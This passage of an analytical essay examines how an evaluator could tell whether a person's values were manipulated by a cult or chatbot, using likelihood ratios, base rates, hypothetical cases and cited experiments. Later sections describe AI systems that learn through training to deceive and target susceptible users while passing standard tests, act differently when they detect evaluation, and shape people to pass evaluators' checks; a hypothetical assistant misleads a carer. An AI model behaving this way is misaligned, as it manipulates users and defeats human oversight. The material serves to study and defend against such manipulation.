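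Preparation can protect values as well as beliefs. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, had people think of arguments defending equality before reading a message against it. They were less persuaded than people who had prepared no defence. In a second experiment, people resisted most when they had both worked out their own arguments and read some supplied by the researchers. They resisted because they argued more against the message.

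A cult could use the same method on Elsa. It could warn her that her family will call her brainwashed, give her a weak version of their worries and let her practise a reply. When her sister later raises the real worries, Elsa has an answer ready and seems to have thought it through.

Testing Elsa with objections that the cult never rehearsed may not help much. In Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation experiments, preparation protected people about equally well against arguments they had seen refuted and against new ones. The protection weakened after about two weeks, so it would be better to test Elsa when she has been away from the cult for longer than that. If she is still a member, reminders may keep the protection going. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes one experiment in which a booster designed to refresh people's memory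 preserved the full effect at 30 days, though boosters in other experiments had less certain results.

How an influencer introduces a view can also make the view harder to change. According to *Opening the mind before it closes*, people who consider a message in light of values important to them think about it more, and their new attitude is then harder to change. This can happen even if they don't see the attitude as expressing their core values. If a chatbot presented ambition to Ruth as a way to help her family, her new view might therefore be more resistant to change, whether or not ambition would really help them.

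Preparing people for opposing arguments isn't in itself a sign of manipulation, since a good teacher also shows students how to answer bad arguments. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, some of whom had played games or watched videos that teach people to recognise misleading news. The training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes this as a direct rebuttal of an earlier re-analysis of just eight studies.

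An evaluator can borrow the method of these experiments, although they didn't test whether people's attitudes survive an attack. Suppose Elsa and a student from the ethics seminar each hear ten sound objections to their new values and ten flawed ones. If Elsa rejects nine of each, she has learned to reject objections regardless of their quality. If the student rejects nine of the flawed ones but only three of the sound ones, she is judging them on their merits. But the evaluator has to decide which objections are sound, and can do this much more confidently for factual claims than for disagreements about what matters.

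### Asking the person to consider the opposite

An evaluator can ask the person to come up with the objections herself, which avoids bringing in another persuader. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a version of this. In one experiment, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first, and an experiment on how people judge someone's personality had a similar result.

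So asking Ruth to be objective will probably achieve little. It would be better to ask how convincing she would find an argument against ambition that was as good as the one that made her more ambitious.

Asking for too many objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of ten objections to her new value may likewise decide that there are few, so it seems safer to ask for two or three.

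The method also tests the change only against objections she can think of, and an influencer may have limited those. The test can itself change her values. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, found that people's values changed when they analysed their reasons for holding them. In a further experiment, this happened only when the researchers hadn't given them arguments for those values. Maio and Olson conclude that people widely share many values but rarely question them and have few arguments for them.

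### When a value doesn't rest on arguments

If Maio and Olson are right, many people would do badly on a counterargument test of values they have held since childhood. Their failure wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated them.

Daniel might do badly too. If a critic told him that improvisation is self-indulgent, he might have no reply except to play a record. But he came to love jazz by listening to it, so his lack of an argument shows only that he isn't good at debating. A better challenge would be another experience, such as a month of listening to the music the critic prefers.

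Other people keep their view after hearing an objection because the objection doesn't address what the view depends on. Around 1980, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked strong supporters of the death penalty whether they had one fundamental reason for supporting it. Most said that it deterred crime. But more than 90% said they would still support it if conclusive evidence showed that it didn't. Their support must have depended on something else, perhaps on what they thought murderers deserve. An evaluator who challenged only the deterrence claim would have mistaken an irrelevant objection for a strong one.

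Commitments cause a different difficulty. A man who has promised to look after his wife through a long illness may have no answer to a friend who points out that he would be happier if he left. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that promises give people *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain considerations. The husband's promise was meant to exclude considerations like his own convenience, so he can keep it without answering his friend. But it doesn't exclude his wife's welfare, because he made the promise for her sake. If he learned that she would be much safer with trained nurses, he ought to think again.

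The cult may ask Elsa to commit in advance to rejecting every objection, including evidence that its leaders lie to her. An evaluator can ask her what would make her reconsider. If she says that nothing could, that is more worrying than if she can't answer a particular objection. It still isn't proof of induced drift, since many parents would say the same about loving their children.

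## Combining the tests into a verdict

An evaluator who runs several of these tests will often get conflicting results. Elsa sincerely says she is glad to love jazz, but she couldn't easily have left the cult. Counting passes and failures would give both results the same weight, even though her gladness is weaker evidence because the cult could have taught it to her.

A better measure of a result is how much more often it turns up after induced drift than after a legitimate change or no change. This is its *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of people with induced drift and 5% of everyone else. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18, so it multiplies the odds of induced drift by 18, much as each of the chatbot's reports doubled Ruth's odds.

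A pass is also evidence. Only 10% of people with induced drift pass, compared with 95% of everyone else, so a pass divides the odds of induced drift by 9.5. If one test raises an alarm and the person passes another, equally accurate test, the two results together multiply the odds by only about 1.9.

Some findings support a verdict of induced value drift only if all of them are true. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that the person's values changed, 70% sure that the influencer caused the change if there was one, and 60% sure that the process was unacceptable if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the verdict is probably wrong even though each finding is likely.

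The 90% and 5% are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how accurate these tests are. Measuring it would be hard because no equivalent of a biopsy can confirm who has undergone induced drift. The calculation also needs the *base rate*, which is how common induced drift is among people like the one being assessed.

### Looking for drift in 1.5 million conversations

Nobody knows that base rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the closest large study, counts something related. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, did not.

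The researchers say that an AI system distorts a person's value judgements when it leads her to make judgements that aren't true to her own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to quit her job and starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she actually cares about. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they looked for the potential for distortion, which arises when a user lets the AI make her moral judgements for her. They rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case might be a user who asks more than 40 times in one conversation whether she is a good person.

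A small AI model first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233. It rated the potential for value judgement distortion as severe in about 1 in 2,100 of all the conversations, moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70. In many of the moderate and severe cases, users asked for a verdict on a partner or on their own behaviour and accepted the answer with little resistance.

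To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for conditions that might make it worse, such as dependence on the AI. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One person's labels are a weak standard for judgements like these. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians assessing chatbot responses about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

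The researchers also deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This helped them test whether the model recognises such cases, but it provides little evidence of how often the model overrates ordinary ones. At the reported rates, the week contained about 7,100 moderate cases and 700 severe ones. If the model wrongly rated about one in ten moderate cases as severe, that error alone could produce 700 severe ratings. Other errors would lower the counts. In a separate check, the filter removed about 12% of the conversations in which the full ratings found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

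The study measures the potential for value judgement distortion in transcripts, and it can't show that anyone's values changed. The researchers found no conversation in the main sample where distortion had visibly happened. It may still have happened, because they could detect it only if the user showed some sign of it, such as regret, in the same conversation.

Potential is also an imperfect guide to influence, because the ratings depend heavily on how often users ask for verdicts. A conversation can be rated mild because the user keeps asking, even if the AI responds well. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots shifted people's value priorities without recommending anything, and most of those conversations would probably have been rated "none".

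The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs that users had adopted a distorted judgement got a smaller share than average. Anthropic describes this as a reversal, with users approving at the time but giving poor ratings once they seem to have acted on what the AI told them. But the researchers compared different conversations, not earlier and later ratings from the same people. The signs of actual distortion also included expressions of regret, so this group was bound to contain dissatisfied users. And the researchers had found no clear example of actual value judgement distortion with which to check the classifier that detected these signs.

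### What rarity does to an accurate test

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 2,100 people has undergone induced drift. The real rate per person could be very different from a rate per conversation, since one person may have hundreds of conversations a year. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users but 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

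Among 2.1 million people, 1,000 would then have undergone induced drift and 2,099,000 would not. The table shows the results of using one or more tests that each catch 90% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of other people. It assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases flagged | Other people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 900 | 104,950 | 0.9% |
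| Two tests, both must agree | 810 | 5,248 | 13% |
| Three tests, all must agree | 729 | 262 | 74% |
| Three tests, any one is enough | 999 | 299,370 | 0.3% |

A single test is wrong in more than 99% of its alarms because legitimate changes are so much more common than induced ones that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of induced changes it catches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* gives the standard medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it, but even doctors often give a much higher figure.

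Requiring all three tests to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses more real cases, 271 of the 1,000. Raising an alarm when any one test is positive catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags almost 300,000 people. Adding tests therefore doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar problem with software that detects AI-generated images. When 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms are correct, compared with 13% for a system that combines several detectors, because the combined system raises many more false alarms.

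Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how strong a test has to be. He studies tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. If the base rate is $\pi$ and at least a share $\alpha$ of alarms should be right, the likelihood ratio has to satisfy

$$LR \geq \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

For an alarm to be right half the time, its likelihood ratio must be 99 if the base rate is 1%, and 2,099 if the base rate is 1 in 2,100. Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

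An evaluator can make alarms much more reliable by testing groups in which induced drift is more common. If 1 in 100 people in a group has undergone induced drift, a single alarm is right 15% of the time, and two agreeing alarms are right 77% of the time. If 1 in 10 has, a single alarm is right 67% of the time. Members of a cult known to use drugs are an obvious group to start with. Conversations about relationships may also be worth examining, since Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

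The evaluator mustn't count the same fact twice. If she tests Ruth because Ruth keeps asking a chatbot for moral verdicts, and sets a high base rate for that reason, she can't also count the requests as an alarm.

### When tests share their mistakes

The 74% figure assumes that the three tests' errors are independent. Suppose all three are interviews with Ruth on the same afternoon, covering whether she endorses her change, how she answers objections and what her reasons are. If she is tired and irritable, she may do badly on all three. In the extreme case, the tests flag exactly the same people, so the second and third add nothing and only 0.9% of alarms are right.

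Even a small overlap between the tests' false alarms makes the combined verdict much less reliable. Suppose one in ten of each test's false alarms has a common cause, such as a bad day, that sets off all three tests, and the rest are independent. That common cause affects 0.5% of the people without induced drift, or about 10,500 people, compared with the 729 real cases that all three tests catch. The share of three-test alarms that are correct drops from 74% to about 6%.

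So before combining results, an evaluator should sort them by where the evidence comes from.

| Source of evidence | Tests that rely on it |
|---|---|
| What the person says now | Later endorsement, her explanations, and her ratings after objections, corrections or a break |
| What she said or did before | Earlier measurements of her values, prior consent, diaries and messages |
| What the influencer did | Saved conversations, its instructions, what it left out |
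| What happened to other people | Comparison groups, swap tests, how many people left |

The first row contains the most tests, but together they may provide little more evidence than one test would. Someone who wants to appear consistent will say she is glad she changed, defend the change and keep her rating steady after every objection. One good result from each row would be better evidence than four from the first.

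Separate sources can still share a mistake if the same person interprets them all. An evaluator who has just read some alarming conversations may hear defensiveness in everything Ruth says. A different person should score each kind of evidence without knowing what the others found.

Unequal scrutiny creates another shared mistake. Pollanen shows in a simplified model that if the police watch one group more closely, its harmless members collect more recorded "risk factors", and predictions about that group become less accurate even if it commits no more violence. Something similar could happen to people with unpopular values. If a woman converts to an unfamiliar religion, her relatives may notice every missed phone call and new friend, while nobody tracks these things in her brother, who has become equally devoted to his job.

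### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a young man grows up in a racist family and comes to reject its views after months of talking to a chatbot. If his parents wrongly conclude that the chatbot manipulated him, they may dismiss his arguments as symptoms of manipulation and take away his phone. The company might respond to such complaints by making the chatbot avoid the topic, which would keep other people from changing their minds for good reasons. A false alarm can therefore lead people to mistake moral growth for damage and give them an excuse to control someone for his own good. Missing real manipulation leaves a person living by values that someone else induced in him, and the influencer remains free to do the same to others.

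How sure an evaluator has to be depends on what she is going to do. Let $F$ be the harm of acting on a false alarm, $M$ the harm of failing to act on a real case, and $p$ the chance that the case is real. Acting does less expected harm when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a chatbot induced Ruth's new ambition. A friend could show her information the chatbot left out. This would waste an evening if Ruth's change was legitimate, but saying nothing might be nine times as bad if it wasn't. The friend should therefore show her if the chance that it was induced is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, which it is. Ruth's brother wants a court to take control of her money to stop her from starting a company. If doing that wrongly would be four times as bad as wrongly leaving her alone, he would need to be more than 80% sure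 that the chatbot induced her ambition.

The threshold changes again if Ruth is about to transfer her savings to the company behind the chatbot. A miss would now cost her a great deal, while a week's delay would cost her little. A 30% chance may well justify the delay, but still not a permanent takeover of her finances.

US law also has different thresholds. Pollanen compares the "preponderance of the evidence" standard of proof, which means more likely than not, with "clear and convincing evidence", which requires substantially more confidence. He adds that existing law doesn't settle how likely a future crime must be to justify detaining someone before trial. The thresholds for Ruth are also matters of judgement, which the formula only makes explicit.

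The right verdict is "cannot tell" when reasonable estimates of the base rate or the tests' accuracy lead to results on both sides of the threshold, and the evaluator can't get evidence that would settle the matter. It is also the usual verdict when nobody recorded the person's earlier values, the conversations are gone and only her own account is left. "Cannot tell" doesn't mean the change was legitimate, and it doesn't rule out easy precautions.

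### A year of conversations

Helen, a hypothetical 52-year-old, looks after her mother, who has dementia. She used to think that adult children should care for their parents at home, whatever the sacrifice. After a year of conversations with an AI assistant, she thinks they owe their parents no more than they owe a good friend, and she plans to move her mother into a care home. Her sister believes the assistant manipulated her. Helen agrees to let an evaluator investigate and hands over her conversations.

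The evaluator first checks that Helen's view has changed. In a repeated survey about duties to parents, she rated the duty to care for parents at home at 6, 6 and 5 on a seven-point scale in three earlier surveys, and at 2 in each of the last two. One person's answers are noisy, but there is little doubt that her view changed, because the drop is large, appears in both recent surveys and matches her plans. Her ratings for caring about other people in general haven't clearly changed, so the evaluator has evidence of a new view about parents but not of a wider change in her values.

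The next question is whether the assistant caused the change. Her mother's illness also got worse during the year, which could have changed Helen's mind without the assistant. A study of similar carers found that 12 in 100 of those who used an assistant changed their view as she did, compared with 8 in 100 of those who didn't. If assistants prevented nobody from changing, about 4 of those 12 would not have changed without one. So the base rate of induced drift among users who changed is at most about 1 in 3, and only if every change that an assistant caused came about unacceptably. If only a tenth of them did, the rate is about 1 in 30.

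The evaluator then looks at Helen's own case. Her messages to her sister began to change in March, soon after her longest conversations with the assistant and four months before her mother's decline. Helen asked the assistant 35 times whether she was a bad daughter. It usually told her she owed her mother nothing, and it called her mother manipulative. It said, falsely, that people with dementia never notice who visits them, and it didn't mention respite care, which gives carers a break. But it also gave her good reasons: she hadn't slept properly for months, and the care home has nurses on duty at night. The assistant's instructions don't mention care homes or family duties.

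Helen's diary from two years ago gives mixed evidence. She hoped she would never put her mother in a home, but she also wished someone would tell her frankly when she was doing too much.

In interviews, Helen says she is relieved to have changed her mind, and she can explain fairly why another carer disagrees with her. She had no trouble giving up the assistant for six weeks, and she kept her new view during that time. When the evaluator corrects the false claim about visits, her rating rises from 2 to 3 and she decides to visit more often. She says she would not accept the same treatment if it had persuaded her to give up her job for her mother.

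The evaluator puts a rough likelihood ratio on each source.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The change began after the long conversations and before her mother's decline | 2 |
| One-sided verdicts, a false claim and a missing option, alongside some good reasons | 4 |
| The diary | 1 |
| All her answers in the interviews, taken together | 1/2 |

The interviews get a single ratio because they all rely on what Helen says now. Overall, they favour legitimate change, but only slightly, because people often endorse induced changes too. Together the ratios multiply the odds of induced drift by 4. If the base rate is 1 in 3, the chance of induced drift is about 67%. If it is 1 in 30, the chance is about 12%.

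The verdict on the change as a whole is "cannot tell", but the evaluator can say more about the part involving Helen's belief about visits. That belief was false, it came from the assistant, and her view shifted when she learned the truth. The argument about night nurses is good no matter who made it.

The evaluator tells Helen about respite care and suggests that she wait a month before selling her mother's house. Both steps do little harm if the assistant did nothing wrong. Her sister wants a court to take the decision away from Helen, which would need much stronger evidence than the evaluator has. Whether the care home would suit her mother is a separate question, which a social worker can help answer without knowing how Helen came to her view.

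New evidence about the assistant could still settle the case. Suppose the evaluator learns that the assistant's maker earns a commission from care homes and secretly trained the assistant to recommend them. If that finding had a likelihood ratio of 50, even the lower estimate would rise from 12% to about 87%.

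## Which tests hold against a capable adversary

The evaluator who interviewed Helen assumed that nobody had prepared her for the questions. If the assistant's maker had known the questions in advance and trained the assistant to produce users who answer them well, the evaluator could have learned very little from Helen's relief, her fair account of the other carer's view and her six easy weeks without the assistant.

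A *capable adversary* is an influencer that knows the tests, predicts the person well and can shape the change so that it passes. Three things determine how dangerous it is:

- *What it knows*: which tests exist, what counts as passing, and perhaps when somebody is running one.
- *What it can predict*: how people in general will respond to it, or how Helen in particular will.
- *Which channels it controls*: only its own conversations with her, or also the news she reads, the people she talks to and the evaluator's files.

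No test could expose an adversary that controlled everything Helen read, everyone she met and every record of her past. It is more useful to ask which tests work against a weaker adversary, such as a chatbot that talks to her every day but can't alter her old diary.

### The argument that markers can be shaped

The case against most of the tests has four premises:

1. Some markers depend only on the person's state of mind after the influence, meaning what she then believes, values, remembers and feels.
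2. Some state of mind contains the induced value and also passes every test of those markers.
3. The adversary knows what such a state looks like.
4. The adversary can bring the person into it.

If all four are true, the adversary can produce induced drift that passes every test of this kind.

The first premise is true of later endorsement, the reasons people give and their ratings after hearing objections. The conclusion doesn't cover old diaries, comparison groups or saved conversations, because the premise is false of them.

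The second premise is plausible for most values, because somebody has usually come to hold the same value legitimately. In Mele's extreme case, brainwashers give Beth the values of her colleague Ann. If Beth now thinks exactly as Ann does, a test that looks only at their present minds must give both the same result. But some induced values would fail the tests, such as one that depends on a false claim the evaluator can correct. The tests therefore restrict the adversary even when they can't stop it. To pass them, it has to avoid plain lies and leave the person able to reason, and she may then come to reject what it taught her.

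An evaluator could attack the third premise by keeping the questions secret. This works against rehearsed answers, but it helps less if the influence has changed what the person thinks, because the person will then answer even unexpected questions sincerely.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it requires the adversary to shape people precisely. But an adversary with partial control can still do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, a test raised an alarm for 90% of people with induced drift and 5% of everyone else. The table shows the results as an adversary gets better at avoiding alarms.

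| Drift cases that raise an alarm | An alarm multiplies the odds of drift by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, an alarm is still fairly strong evidence of drift, but a pass is now almost no evidence against it. So an evaluator who suspects a capable adversary should stop relying on passes well before she starts ignoring alarms.

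### How persuasive AI systems are now

The best evidence on present capability is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

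| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

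The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely tracked the average persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

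Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information explains much of the AI's lead. This is plausible, but they changed length and speed together, so people talking to the slower AI also had more time to think of objections.

The effects had largely faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation.

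These results give only limited support to the fourth premise. The AI raised average support a lot, but that doesn't show it can bring a chosen person into a chosen state of mind. Of those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so more than half didn't. The experiments also dealt with policy opinions, and lasting values are probably harder to change.

However, an adversary with daily access wouldn't have to rely on one conversation. Ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points if the 1.9 points left by each one added up, but only 1.9 points if each one refreshed the same shift. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

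People might protect themselves by learning which advisers to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with reasoning questions that have right answers. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions. Some then discussed five of them with an AI, which argued for the right answer in either all of the first four discussions or none of them. The fifth discussion was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students accepted the AI's answer.

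| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Students who never saw the correct answers apparently didn't trust the AI any less after it made mistakes. Ruth is in the same position when she asks a chatbot how much her career should matter, because nobody can show her the correct answer afterwards. If she has checked its answers about tax and found them right, she may trust it too much about ambition.

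### Training can find these routes by itself

An adversary in this sense doesn't need a plan or a malicious owner. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A system with this incentive may still not manipulate anyone, since it may never discover the behaviour that raises its reward.

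*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* includes a theorem about when a system has an incentive to influence a person. It covers models in which the system can switch the person, once and permanently, from one state of mind to another. If the average reward per step after the switch is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, a system that maximizes the total of the person's ratings at each moment will make the switch if it plans far enough ahead. The later gains eventually outweigh any reward lost in making the switch. Making systems short-sighted isn't a complete remedy, since clickbait brings reward immediately and erodes the user's trust only later.

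An experiment has shown that simple training methods can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to win approval from users simulated by other AI models. Nobody instructed the chatbots to manipulate anyone, but within a few rounds of training they had learned to deceive users or encourage harmful choices when this earned better ratings.

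The researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between it and the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores in some cases but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in one setting the chatbot steered users more subtly instead of lying openly.

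These users were artificial, and the experiment measured their ratings, not their values. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were easily led, but report that the result didn't depend on this. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and target a susceptible minority, but not how often this happens with real people.

Later work supports parts of this picture. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting and contrasts it with training in which the system can't see what type of user it has. Theory predicts that such a system will serve an average of all types, so any harmful habit it learns may reach everyone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, judges thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery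 is common, so a system trained on them can learn to flatter instead of help.

Targeting is a serious problem for an evaluator who looks at averages. If an influencer shifts 2% of its users by two standard deviations and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by only 0.04 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, detecting that takes 9,800 people in each group, compared with 98 for a shift of 0.4 standard deviations that everyone shares. The evaluator should also look for a small number of people who have moved unusually far.

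### The tests under attack

The table assumes an adversary that talks to the person often, knows the tests and can predict her fairly well.

| Test | What the adversary would have to control | Does the test fail? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values | When measurement begins, or her chances to change | Yes | Measurements from before contact |
| Response to reasons | Which true evidence she sees | Yes | Detection of cruder methods |
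| Freedom to leave | Whether she wants to leave | Mostly | Barriers that others can check, such as lost money |
| Fading | Her surroundings afterwards | Yes, if contact continues | A long break that somebody else supervises |
| Correction | Information the evaluator doesn't have | Yes, if it uses selected truths | Correction of identifiable false claims |
| Later endorsement | The standards she judges by | Yes | Comparison with her earlier standards |
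| Surviving objections | Which objections it has prepared her for | Mostly | Objections to factual claims |
| Prior consent | The record, or her views before she made it | No, if the record came first | Her view of the methods |
| Random comparison group | Who is in the group, and what reaches them | No, if the group stays unexposed | Evidence of average effects |
| Swap test | Both influencers, or how they behave during the test | Only if it can recognise or control the test | Evidence about cause |
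| Checks on the influencer | The saved conversations and instructions | No, if someone else holds them | Lies, and omissions that someone looks for |

The first seven tests fail or weaken because the adversary can alter the evidence by influencing the person. The other four are the most likely to hold because they use evidence from before the influence, from other people or from the influencer itself. Of these four, the swap test adds little to the random comparison and has the same weaknesses.

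### Records made before contact

An influencer can't change what Ruth wrote before they met, as long as somebody else keeps the record. If she said beforehand that she would refuse influence that had a hidden aim, her later gratitude doesn't change that answer.

This protection disappears if the influence begins before the records do. A child who starts using an AI assistant at six may have no record of their values from before then. Once nearly everyone grows up with such systems, the makers of those systems will have had a chance to shape even the earliest useful records.

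Records also become outdated. Young adults in the Dutch panel often ranked their values differently twelve years later. Part of that difference is noise, but a record made at 20 is still a weak guide to what the same person would have wanted at 32 without the influencer. Yearly updates don't solve this, because they are made after contact with the influencer. An evaluator can keep every version and see when the answers began to change, but she can't get a record that is both recent and certainly free of influence.

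A capable adversary could also stay within the terms a person consented to. If Ruth agreed in advance to "arguments I can check", the chatbot kept to the agreement when it showed her ten true but one-sided reports. She would have been safer if she had agreed only to a fair sample of the evidence.

### People the influencer never reaches

An adversarial chatbot can influence the people it talks to, but not which people are randomly assigned to use it. If researchers randomly assign some people to go without the chatbot, they can detect a general drift among its users by comparing the two groups, even if every user passes every interview.

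The comparison fails when nobody can be kept away from the chatbot, and it weakens when users pass the chatbot's influence on to people who don't use it. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users by 0.4 standard deviations, and people without it pick up half of that shift from friends who use it. The measured difference is then only 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers need 392 people in each group to detect it instead of 98. They can reduce this problem by keeping the chatbot out of randomly chosen towns, since people mostly influence their neighbours. But people in the same town may change together, so the study needs many towns, and residents of the towns without the chatbot lose any benefits it provides.

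An adversary that knows about the trial could also behave well until it ends. The comparison group therefore has to be permanent, or the researchers have to keep the measurement times secret. Even a perfect comparison shows only that the influencer caused a change, and the ethics seminar caused one too.

### Limits on what the influencer may do

Rules about the influencer's conduct can be applied without questioning the person being influenced. The obvious rule is to require truthfulness. This made the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories less persuasive, but an influencer can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to present.

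Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a related gap mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, an AI system has to give a series of estimates that need only be sufficiently accurate, so it can slant each one slightly without losing the debate. What the slants convey about some other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland et al. propose checking for slants that persist across rounds.

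An evaluator can do something similar with Ruth's conversations. Suppose she asked the assistant about 20 close choices between work and friends, and it favoured work every time. Each answer might be defensible. But if an unslanted assistant would favour work half the time, it would do so in all 20 cases only about once in a million. This check needs many conversations, and somebody has to judge whether the choices were close.

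Limiting how fast or how much an AI can communicate also reduces its persuasive effect without removing it. Hackenburg and colleagues' slower AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A daily word limit would make a chatbot worse at explaining a medical diagnosis, and a company could get round it by offering a second product.

Another option is to restrict the information an influencer has about its audience. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can't target any one of them. A chatbot that keeps no memory of its users is less able to exploit an individual's weaknesses, though people reveal a lot in one conversation.

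All these limits depend on inspection. A system that can detect a staged test may behave differently there, so auditors should read real conversations from a random sample of users, with their permission. If an influencer targets 2% of its users, a sample of 500 will include about ten targeted users. A sample of 50 would miss every targeted user about 36% of the time.

### Setting equally able advocates against each other

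An evaluator who can't outthink the adversary might use another system that can. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the debater arguing for the true answer would have an advantage even if the judge couldn't have found that answer alone.

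*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives this hope some support. In the experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It didn't improve when they had a single AI adviser that might be arguing for either statement. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

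But guessing would be right half the time, and single judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported $p$-value is 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence of this. Debate helped some weaker AI judges and apparently hurt others.

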